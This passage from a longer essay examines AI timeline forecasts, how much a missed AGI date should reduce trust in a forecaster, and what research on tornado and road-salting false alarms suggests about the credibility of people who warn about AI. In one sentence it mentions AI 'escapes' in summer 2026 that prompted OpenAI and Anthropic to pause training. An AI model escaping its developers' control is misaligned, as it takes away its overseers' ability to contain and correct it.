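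Even without such agreements, some forecasts will be tested on known dates. Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's forecast is due in July 2027. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts in the field 9%. Only five of those experts answered, so the result will be weak evidence about experts in general. But other questions due that year, on employment and the size of the software industry, will provide the first real evidence on whether people who predict AI well over two or three years can also do it over eight.

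## What a missed date shows about the forecast behind it

When a forecast's date passes, the forecast loses more credit if the forecaster had given a higher probability to the event happening by then. If Greenblatt's test goes against Anthropic in July 2027, the failure will count for more if the company meant that it expected powerful AI by then than if it meant only that such AI could arrive. Probability theory makes this difference exact and also shows why an honest forecaster's date will often move later as time passes.

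### How a date recedes without a change of mind

In the Forethought essay, Ord split Kokotajlo's AGI forecast by presidential term, with 28% for the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. If January 2029 comes without AGI and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime, he can rule out the first 28%. The remaining shares add up to 72%, so he has to divide each by 0.72 to bring the total back to 100%. That gives about 49% for the term that begins in 2029, 18% for the next and 33% for later ones.

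His median also moves later. The chance of arrival by date t, given no arrival by an earlier date s, is (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)), where F is the original curve. With F(s) at 0.28, this chance reaches one half when F(t) is 0.64. Kokotajlo's original curve is at 0.63 in January 2033, so his median moves from 2030 to shortly after that date, even though he has not changed his view of how likely the later years are relative to one another.

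If an event has a steady chance of occurring, its median date moves back with each year that it doesn't happen. With a 16% chance in each such year, the median is always about four years off. A forecast that put AGI about four years away in March 2026, and would put it about four years away again in January 2029, fits this pattern, though it looks like an excuse to an outsider.

The probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date is a better measure. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 63% chance of arriving by January 2033, and would lower that to 49% if it had not arrived by January 2029. He also gave it a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029, in which case the figure would rise to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 63%, his original estimate. Honest forecasters should expect the rises and falls in their probabilities to balance on average, even though most of the changes for a single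 event may be small falls.

In practice, Kokotajlo would also have a lot of other evidence by 2029. He would have reason to expect AGI well before 2033 if AI were doing most AI research by then, or much later than 2033 if progress had stalled.

### Why confident forecasts lose more

When we divide by 0.72, we assume the rest of the curve is right. To judge how much a missed date should lower our confidence in the reasoning behind a curve, we have to compare that curve with a rival. For example, two models of AI progress might look equally credible, so each starts with a 50% chance of being the right one. The fast model gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by some deadline, and the slow model gives it 10%. If the deadline passes without AGI, the fast model's chance of being right falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, because that outcome had a 40% chance under the fast model and a 90% chance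 under the slow one.

Suppose the fast model's probability of arrival by the predicted date rises to 95% and the slow model's rises to 20%. The same miss then lowers the probability that the fast model is right to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%.

| Fast model's chance of arrival by the deadline | Slow model's chance | Belief in the fast model after a miss | Belief in the fast model after a hit |
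|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| 95% | 20% | 6% | 83% |
| 28% (Kokotajlo, by January 2029) | 10% (Ord, by about March 2029) | 44% | 74% |

The first two rows use invented numbers, while the third uses Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts from March 2026, whose milestones differ slightly. Someone who initially found the two men equally credible should still give Kokotajlo 44% if nothing has happened by early 2029, only slightly below the 50% they started with. Even by January 2037, that figure would be a little under a third.

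The result also depends on how confident people were before the miss. Someone who was 90% sure of the fast model in the first row would still be 80% sure afterward, while someone who gave it 10% would drop to about 5%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they will still disagree about what the miss showed.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts that turn out too slow. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. From this the forecasters calculated that AI's own help had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even under the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. If the chance had been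 30% under a rival model, and the two models had started out equally credible, the rival would now have about an 88% chance of being the better one.

In one response, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, which is the same kind of step as dividing by 0.72. In those futures, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. But the model had assigned so little probability to what happened that its forecasts are doubtful even after this filtering. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

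All of them now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AGI, in Kokotajlo's strict sense, at 35 to 65% before 2028. Those are much bolder claims than the 27% by 2028 that Ord reported in March, so their credibility will suffer more if 2027 ends without AGI. Suppose we start out giving equal credence, 50% each, to a forecaster in that range and a sceptic who gave 10%. If AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, our credence in the forecaster should fall to 42% if they gave 35%, and to 28% if they gave 65%.

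A missed date might also count against only part of a forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings are evidence about the automation of AI research but not about the next step, from AI that excels at research to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines often think this step depends on collecting data in fields outside AI, which better research alone would not supply. If superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027 and AGI was still missing years later, the forecasters would have been right about research and wrong about the step after it. Reporting only that they had "missed 2027" would leave out what they got right, which is the more useful half of the result.

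### When postponement becomes evasion

A forecast can never be proved wrong if the forecaster moves the date whenever it gets close. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, accuses people who expect AGI soon of "kicking the can down the road". It cites *AI 2027*, which it says had become AI 2029, and Metaculus, where the expected date had slipped from 2030 to 2033 within a year. It compares these forecasters to Elon Musk, who has predicted every year since about 2018 that Teslas would be fully self-driving, or nearly so, in about a year.

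According to the essay, moving a date can be reasonable, but there is no easy way to tell when a moderate adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated.

How much a run of missed dates counts against a forecaster depends partly on the probability they gave each prediction. The chance of the whole run is the product of the chances they allowed for each miss. If Musk had given each of seven yearly predictions a 50% chance, all seven would fail less than 1% of the time, and at 80% the chance would be about 1 in 78,000. But someone who gave the event a 16% chance each year should expect seven misses in a row about 30% of the time. If the forecaster never stated a probability, nobody can tell whether the run is damning or ordinary.

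Kokotajlo and Lifland have given many median dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians up to January 2026. The April 2026 figures below apply the shift of about a year and a half that they announced that month.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
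| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

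None of Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates for AGI has passed yet, so they have no successful AGI forecasts so far. But comparing them with Musk is still unfair to them at this point, because he moved his date after missing it, whereas they moved theirs years ahead of time. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025, and that forecast still comes due next year, even though he has since revised it.

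The medians have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, about three and a half years later during 2025, and then earlier again. Someone who started following the forecasts when *AI 2027* appeared would have seen only delays for the rest of that year.

Those delays did reflect real changes of mind, though. Twelve months without AGI would alone have pushed Kokotajlo's median back by well under a year, and he gave other reasons for the rest. In February 2025 he credited an argument developed by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, though he suspected that disappointing results from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions. In August he said he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just explained his own change of view.

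Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that progress that year would be very fast. AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August, on METR's measure, but it was not. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had thought possible. A forecaster who had allowed for even faster progress can therefore move a forecast date later while AI improves faster than before. This would look like evasion to a reader who had never seen the earlier expectation, which is a good reason to publish that expectation.

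Lifland's reasons are less clear. In 2022 he moved his median from 2060 to 2050 after underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and in 2025 he moved it to a later date, partly because of corrections to the team's model. He says he has forgotten exactly why he moved it in 2024, but he thinks one cause was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Being around such people is weak evidence about AI at best, though readers can discount that influence more easily because he disclosed it.

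Some of the reasons for the move in April 2026 are also hard to check. The AI Futures Project cited a new version of METR's measurements and results from newly tested models, which anyone can look up. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need to do, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, both with 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been a sound judgment, but it lowered the requirement without showing that AI had become more capable.

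A change in what is being forecast deserves more suspicion. Some of Kokotajlo's early entries concern related but different milestones. The 2018 figure is inferred from an answer about machines reaching parity with humans, and the one from November 2020 refers to a "point of no return". The AI Futures Project discloses this, so readers can decide how much the long-run comparison is worth. Amodei's defence of his prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 is a clearer case of evasion, because it added limits that the original prediction did not have. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* recounts that when the prediction failed, he said it was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, then narrowed this to many teams there when pressed.

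Press criticism of *AI 2027* rested partly on a confusion. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with the date that the team's new model gave when every input was set to its median. That gap does not show how far anyone's forecast had moved. The inputs were also Lifland's, though the articles implied that the result was Kokotajlo's view. Astral Codex Ten reported the 2028 median when the scenario came out. This suggests that the note about their later medians, which Kokotajlo and colleagues added to the scenario only in November 2025, was not an excuse made up afterwards.

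The essay argued more broadly that AI had little practical or financial value for businesses and that AGI was "not even close". Events have since weakened that argument. Todd found that revenue and many abilities then grew faster than most forecasters expected. If Kokotajlo had responded to the criticism in December 2025 by moving his dates much later, he would have had to move them back further afterwards. By August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put his median for the Automated Coder at November 2027 and Lifland's at January 2030, both about two years earlier than in January 2026.

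When forecasters frequently reverse their forecasts, their latest date also deserves less trust than its precision suggests. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can shift arrival by years, so honest forecasters will sometimes revise their dates a lot after a single report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people reacting to the November forecasts were catching up on evidence they should have used months before, and worries that some had now gone too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

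### Forecasts that change what happens

Lifland and colleagues wrote their November forecast partly in the hope of preventing what it describes. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments believed the forecast and complied, no superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, and the forecast would look wrong.

Publishing a forecast can change the chance that it comes true. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if development doesn't slow down and a 10% chance if it does. If a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Now suppose the forecaster publishes a frightening report that raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%. The overall chance drops to 30%, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology. To give an accurate overall figure, the forecaster would have to predict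 how persuasive the report will be.

Warnings can also hasten AI's arrival. If Marcus is right that talk of imminent AGI brought in money and sped up the race, some early forecasts will look better than their reasoning justifies.

The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by forecasting on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In the example, the probability stays at 60% however many people the report persuades. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that this approach is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

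A drawback of conditional forecasts is that they cannot be proved wrong when their condition isn't met. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicted in 2025 that people would use this as an excuse if AGI did not arrive. It said they might claim that the technology had been on course and that safety measures, perhaps won by their own campaigning, had held it back. Such a claim would be hard to disprove because it is about a world without those measures.

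No real industry literally moves "as fast as is technically feasible", because companies always run short of money, chips or electricity. A forecaster could blame any of these shortages for a miss. The phrase that Lifland and colleagues used in November, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is stricter. A stock market crash that cut off investment would not be deliberate, so it would not excuse a miss. But "substantial" is still open to argument. For example, people could disagree about whether the steps OpenAI and Anthropic took to pause training after the escapes of summer 2026 were a substantial slowdown or a brief interruption.

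Forecasters could settle most of this in advance. They could say, for example, that the only events that will count are a halt of at least three months in training at the leading companies or a legal cap on computing power. They could also publish the overall probability beside the conditional one, so that people can score at least one forecast whatever happens.

A slowdown can explain a missed date only if it was large enough to cause the delay. A six-month pause can account for roughly six months of delay, but not for ten years. The AI Futures Project's model now simulates the leading company's training runs, which lets the team estimate how limits on computing power would affect progress. After a slowdown, the team could enter the computing power companies actually used and see what date the model gives. If that date had also passed, the model itself was wrong.

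Predictions about intermediate steps are most useful if people grade them before any slowdown begins. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first grades for *AI 2027* months before the summer's pauses in training, so the pauses can't have caused the delay the two had already found.

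## Whether missed forecasts cost the people who warn their credibility

A missed date may be a weak reason to distrust a forecast, but most listeners never work out how much it should lower their trust. They might ignore the miss, or they might stop listening to the forecaster and to everyone who sounds similar. No published poll seems to have followed the same people before and after an AI forecast failed. The closest evidence comes from weather warnings, which fail often enough for researchers to study how people respond.

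Missed forecasts could make people respond less to later warnings. Psychologists call this the false alarm effect, or the cry wolf effect.

### Tornadoes and icy roads

Roughly three out of four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in regions where that proportion is higher. They studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher.

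That is a large effect, though casualty records can't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues studied people's responses more directly by interviewing households within a month of a severe storm. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking action.

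They urged caution about this result, which is puzzling because the households had hardly noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to report what they have learned, or counties with many false alarms differ in some other way.

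*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that neither a county's false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people had acted on a warning. The study surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to five years of county records. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. The county records were a rough measure, though. About 30% of respondents lived where no warning had come true in five years, which suggests that many of the ratios were based on only a few warnings.

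A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of a series of winter nights. LeClerc's fuller account, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), covers 354 participants and 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily a computer aid advised the students to salt.

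| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Freezing nights it missed, out of 18 | Students' trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students decided as they would have without the advice. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but at the 40% threshold, where the aid missed most of the freezing nights, the advice no longer had any influence. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions, but this was a weak test of the false alarm effect because the false alarm ratio fell only from 64% to 60%.

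Telling students the probability of freezing helped more. Among students whose aid used the 20% threshold, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved their decisions. Their trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though that increase could have been due to chance.

The weather research therefore gives some support to the fear of crying wolf, but the effect doesn't always occur and isn't always large. The findings also may not apply directly to AI. The students saw the outcome of each forecast immediately and then got another one, whereas a forecast of AGI can take decades to resolve. Tornado false alarms also get little notice, because nobody tells the public that a warning has failed. A newspaper can easily print an AI forecaster's old date beside the new one, so AI forecasters may lose more trust for a miss than a weather service would.

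A forecaster who fears false alarms can warn less often. American tornado forecasters have done this by raising their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The change reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit. But his paper with Sutter had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by improving one at the expense of the other. AI researchers who stay silent until they are sure face the same tradeoff between false alarms and late or missed warnings.

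### Two disasters that did not happen

In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits might fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments spent billions on repairs, a United Nations centre tracked preparations around the world, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a fault in their early warning systems from starting a nuclear war. The date passed quietly, and many people now remember the year 2000 bug as a panic. Critics of AI safety often cite it as one.

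A successful warning can evidently damage the reputation of those who gave it, because the public sees the quiet outcome and not the repairs. If governments restrained AI and no catastrophe followed, the people who had asked for restraint might lose credibility in the same way. The comparison with Y2K is much weaker if AI companies carry on as before and AGI is simply late. The Y2K bug had a fixed date and a known repair, while nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how to make it safe.

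Nuclear war is closer to AI in this respect, because nobody can say when it might happen. Many people in the early Cold War expected a country to use nuclear weapons in war again soon. None has since 1945, yet governments and the public still take the danger seriously. This suggests that a warning can stay credible through decades without the disaster.

But campaigners against nuclear weapons don't have to prove that the weapons exist or that they kill, because everyone knows what happened to Hiroshima, while people who warn about superintelligence have to persuade listeners that it is possible. Most warnings of nuclear war also say that it could happen in any year, so they can't miss a predicted date. The nuclear example is therefore more encouraging for Russell and Yudkowsky, who don't rest their case on a date, than for forecasters who name a year.

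### What officials concluded from GPT-5

AI forecasters lost some credibility in 2025, before any of their main dates had passed. Early that year, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people that AGI was near. In the second half of the year, according to Wiblin (2026), forecasts moved later than they had been before those models appeared.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was a large part of the disappointment. Altman had compared it to a "PhD-level expert" in every subject. Customers ran into bugs and found that OpenAI had cut off its older models, a decision it quickly reversed. The model still set records on benchmarks, but Obsolete reports that many people found it worse in everyday use, perhaps unfairly.

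Within days, the White House's adviser on AI, David Sacks, declared in a post that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints it in full. Sacks described these narratives as the belief that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become godlike. Instead, five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Freely downloadable models offered most of the same capability at a fraction of the cost, and AI still needed people to set its goals and check its work. Sacks concluded that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he allowed that this could change.

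Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) said the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further than Sacks, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

It's hard to see what had disproved the prediction that AGI was near. *AI 2027*, published four months earlier, did not expect AI progress to speed up dramatically until 2027, so similar models from several companies in August 2025 were roughly what both sides should have expected. The close competition did count against the idea that one company would pull far ahead, but that idea concerns the structure of the industry, not when AGI will arrive.

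Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied that GPT-5 fitted METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. Its concern was that the main damage would be a false sense of security among people like Sacks. But it reported METR's finding that AI agents often wrote working code that needed tidying before anyone could use it, so a system could stay on the trend yet be less useful than its score implied.

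Most of the 20 people Garrison Lovely interviewed for MIT Technology Review that autumn saw GPT-5 as a distraction. Kokotajlo described the posts by Sacks and Krishnan as "deranged and/or dishonest", and said that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was relieved: "Thank God we have more time." Lovely noticed a tension between these two reactions. More time is good news only if someone uses it, and the interviewees feared that policymakers in Washington would treat the delay as a reason to do nothing.

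The federal effort to limit AI regulation began before the disappointment over GPT-5. The White House removed barriers to AI development in January 2025, seven months before the model's release, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Congress was already debating a ban on state AI laws in June. When it declined to pass one, President Trump continued the effort in December with an executive order that tried to achieve much the same thing. California, meanwhile, passed SB 53, the country's first major AI safety law, in September.

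Disappointment with GPT-5 seems to have given officials a new argument for what they already wanted. Fortune (2026) reports that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism about AI could lose America the race. That objection applies to gloomy warnings whether or not they are accurate. We can't rule out that GPT-5 also made some undecided legislators less willing to act, since nobody appears to have asked them.

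### The newspapers and AI 2027

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a Guardian story reprinted in the Irish Examiner, said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Daily Mirror promised to tell readers exactly how long humanity had left.

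The AI Futures Project published a list of mistakes in press coverage of its forecasts. It said that Inc, the Guardian and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident some AI milestone would arrive in 2027. It also said that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the scenario's modal year with a median-based date from the new model, and had mistaken Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's. The Post had also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

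Still, the newspapers had the direction right, because Kokotajlo's median had moved later during 2025. The team accepted some of the blame for the faulty comparisons because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default, but could do little about the title, which still contains the year that caused most of the confusion.

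It isn't clear that the stories did lasting harm. At least one sceptical reader was unmoved by the delay. Writing about the scenario later that month, The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, called its timing "a small criticism", suggested adding 20 years, and asked, "Does that make you feel much better?" One blogger's reaction is little evidence of what the public thinks, but it shows that people can reject a forecast's date and still share its concern.

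### Who pays for a missed date

Sacks called people "Doomers" whether they had predicted AGI by 2027, predicted it for 2050 or refused to predict it at all. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether an early forecast puts only the forecaster's reputation at risk or that of everyone who shares the concern.

Some people who warn about AI think a missed forecast will damage the credibility of all of them. Their best-known publications, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, both feature 2027, so an outsider could reasonably take that year as the common view. Colleagues who expect later dates therefore have a reason to object publicly before the year passes. Others reply that critics shouldn't judge a whole movement by a few of its members, and that someone like Ajeya Cotra, who openly gave longer timelines, would deserve credit if AGI were late.

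Logically, a missed forecast should count against other people only to the extent that they relied on the same reasoning. If *AI 2027* proves wrong because AI speeds up research less than its authors assumed, that would weaken every forecast built on the same assumption, but not Russell's claim that machines more capable than people could be hard to control.

Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The service is a single organisation that issues official warnings, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for all of them. AI safety has no such body, but the public may still hold the whole field responsible for one person's missed forecast.

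Kokotajlo's forecast may also have helped his colleagues, if it drew as many newcomers into the field as Lifland believes. Marcus, however, thinks the early dates have harmed everyone who wants AI to be safe.

Sceptics run less risk of losing credibility over a missed forecast. A writer for The Argument who reviewed people's predictions about AI for 2025 found that "predictions-from-vibes" had done especially badly. Some people had assumed that AI would have no economic effect because they hated it, and others that it would enrich everyone smoothly because they liked technology. Neither group's mistakes are likely to make headlines, because vague expectations don't include a date that newspapers can report.

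### How many false alarms are reasonable

Katja Grace, who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, thinks people have become too afraid of crying wolf. People have asked her several times whether AI safety researchers raised a false alarm about some earlier GPT model. Her instinct was to say she didn't remember one, but she came to think this was a mistake, because it implies that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

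She argues that if a wolf attack would do 100 times as much damage as a needless alarm, it is worth raising as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. In general, if an alarm does harm C and prevents a loss of L when the danger is real, it is worth raising whenever the probability of danger is above C/L, which is 1% in this example. A sensible person who follows this rule will raise mostly false alarms.

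The calculation holds only if the alarm always works. If the villagers save the flock only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2% and the acceptable number of false alarms falls to 49. Someone proposing a drastic AI policy therefore has to show both that the danger is serious and that the policy would help.

A common reply is that the shepherd isn't the only one burdened by a false alarm. The neighbours have to drop their work and run up the hill, and they don't own the sheep. If an attack would be 100 times as bad as responding to an alarm for the shepherd, but only 10 times as bad for the neighbours, the shepherd will want to report any danger above 1%, while the neighbours will want to hear only about dangers above 10%. At 5%, the neighbours are right to stay at home even though the shepherd is right to shout. After enough of these alarms, they will stop coming even when the danger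 is much greater.

*The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when each warning covered whole counties. As the title suggests, warning only the places in a storm's path saves some of that time.

Human extinction would harm everyone as much as the person warning of it, which removes part of the conflict between that person and the listeners. But people still disagree about the probability, and the response would burden some of them more than others. A halt to AI development would hurt an AI company or a patient waiting for a new drug far more than a safety researcher. Requiring the largest companies to test their models for dangerous abilities would affect far fewer people. As with tornadoes, a narrower warning can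 be wrong more often before listeners have good reason to resent it.

Grace acknowledges that her argument could excuse an alarmist forever, since someone who warns of unlikely dangers can always say the danger was unlikely. She would like people to keep detailed records of one another's predictions and score them properly. A simpler test is whether the forecaster was honest. In Aesop's version of the fable, the boy knew there was no wolf, so the villagers were punishing a liar. Someone who exaggerated to get attention is comparable to the boy, but a forecaster who honestly gave a 20% chance is not.

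### Whether visible progress would protect the warners

Since 2023, some people in AI safety have worried that warnings about AI came too early to stay credible. That year, many prominent scientists and company leaders warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and politicians risked some of their reputation by taking the warnings seriously. If AGI is still decades away, the years before it arrives will bring useful products and some ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. The warnings may then look foolish just as the real danger approaches, and politicians who remember them will be harder to persuade again.

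Others think this is unlikely, because AI would keep improving in the meantime. Even if AGI were 20 or 30 years away, AI in 2033 would be doing things that had once seemed remote, and people would expect more to follow. Few would conclude that nothing had happened. Sceptics of this view answer that millions of people could benefit from AI every day without seeing the kind of harm that researchers had warned about, and conclude that it was safe.

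Events since GPT-5 favour the optimists so far. Thirteen months after Sacks declared the warnings wrong, Coxon's resignation post reached a very large audience, and senators from both parties responded. That month, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported estimates of the risk of catastrophe from Hinton, Amodei and Musk. All three had made well-known predictions about AI that failed, yet reporters still wanted their opinions.

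But this was an easy test, because the period of disappointment was short, AI improved quickly afterwards, and AI models had just broken into real companies. It doesn't show what would happen after fifteen years of slow progress. A long stall is one of the likelier ways for AGI to arrive decades late, and it would remove the visible improvement that the optimists' argument depends on. In one of the experiments in LeClerc's dissertation, participants who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

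### Better ways to state a forecast

The salting experiment is the best available evidence that wording matters, and it supports giving a probability. Listeners who are told that AGI will arrive in 2027 have good reason to feel misled if it hasn't arrived by 2028, whereas those told there is a 28% chance by January 2029 should expect that it probably won't have arrived by then, and may even find the forecaster more candid.

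Giving a probability without advice can also lead to bad decisions. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, participants who saw a 17 to 23% or so chance of freezing salted the roads less often than those who saw only a predicted temperature, although salting was the better choice. Many AI forecasts for the next few years are in or near that range, and a minister might hear "28%" as "probably not". Participants decided best when they got both the probability and the advice. An AI forecaster could likewise say that AGI before 2029 is unlikely, give the figure, and explain why a risk of that size justifies better security at AI companies.

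The probabilities in these experiments came from weather models that meteorologists can check against thousands of nights, which nobody can do with a probability for AGI. Hinton, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Forecasters who give a precise figure could lose trust if people later learn how little it was based on, so they should also say how they arrived at it and how much it has changed.

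If *AI 2027* had opened with Kokotajlo's median and 80% interval, reporters would have had more than the year in the title to compare with his new figures during the confusion of January 2026. But an honest range has to be wide, and if it runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, many readers will remember only the first date. It would also help to give a probability for the most prominent year. A scenario set in 2027 could state on its first page how likely its authors think AGI is by then.

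Intermediate predictions let both sides check a forecast before its final date. Sacks could treat GPT-5 as a refutation partly because few readers knew what *AI 2027* had predicted for August 2025. A short public list of its predictions for the end of each year would have made his claim easier to judge, and would also have made any errors in the forecast easier to see.

Forecasters may keep more of their credibility if they publicly grade their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did in February 2026. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, about 41% of people described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35%, some of whom spoke of lies, described it as a warning without good cause. LeClerc cites research on warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. A forecaster who promptly explains a miss may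 therefore persuade more people that the warning was reasonable. No one has shown that this works for AI forecasts, and opponents can quote an admission of error.

### What would settle the question

Existing surveys cover related subjects. *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025) reports when Swedes expect AI to reach various milestones, and finds that nearly half are mainly optimistic about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have studied politicians' opinions of AI much less than the public's, and compares officials' answers in 2022 and 2023. A survey of trust after a missed forecast could also question a group at intervals.

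Researchers could ask a few thousand people, and as many legislators and their staff as agree to take part, whether they have heard that AGI might arrive by 2027. They could also ask how much they trust the people who made that forecast, how much they trust AI safety researchers in general, and whether they support measures such as compulsory testing. If 2027 ended without AGI, the researchers would ask the same people the same questions in 2028 and again a few years later. If trust fell only in the forecasters, the missed forecast would have damaged only their credibility. The damage would have spread to the whole field if trust in other researchers and support for testing also fell, and fell most among those who had heard the forecast.

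Other news would affect answers to the survey, so an experiment should accompany it. Participants could read a warning about an unfamiliar technology from an invented expert. Depending on their group, the warning would give a single year, a probability, a range or no date. They would then learn that many years had passed without the event, and half would also learn that the technology had improved dramatically in the meantime. They would then read a new warning, either from the same expert or from a colleague, and say how much they would pay for precautions. With 300 people in each of the sixteen groups, the experiment would need 4,800 participants, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms.

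The experiment could start at any time, but the survey needs its first round of answers before the end of 2027, because people who already know how a forecast turned out don't reliably remember how much they believed it.

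## Whether later arrival weakens the case for acting now

If transformative AI arrives later than predicted, say in 2038 instead of 2030, the case for acting now weakens for expensive measures that work quickly, because a government can adopt them later and still be in time. The case for cheap measures weakens much less. For some slow projects the case becomes stronger, since a ten-year project has little point if AI will arrive in four years.

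### The latest safe start

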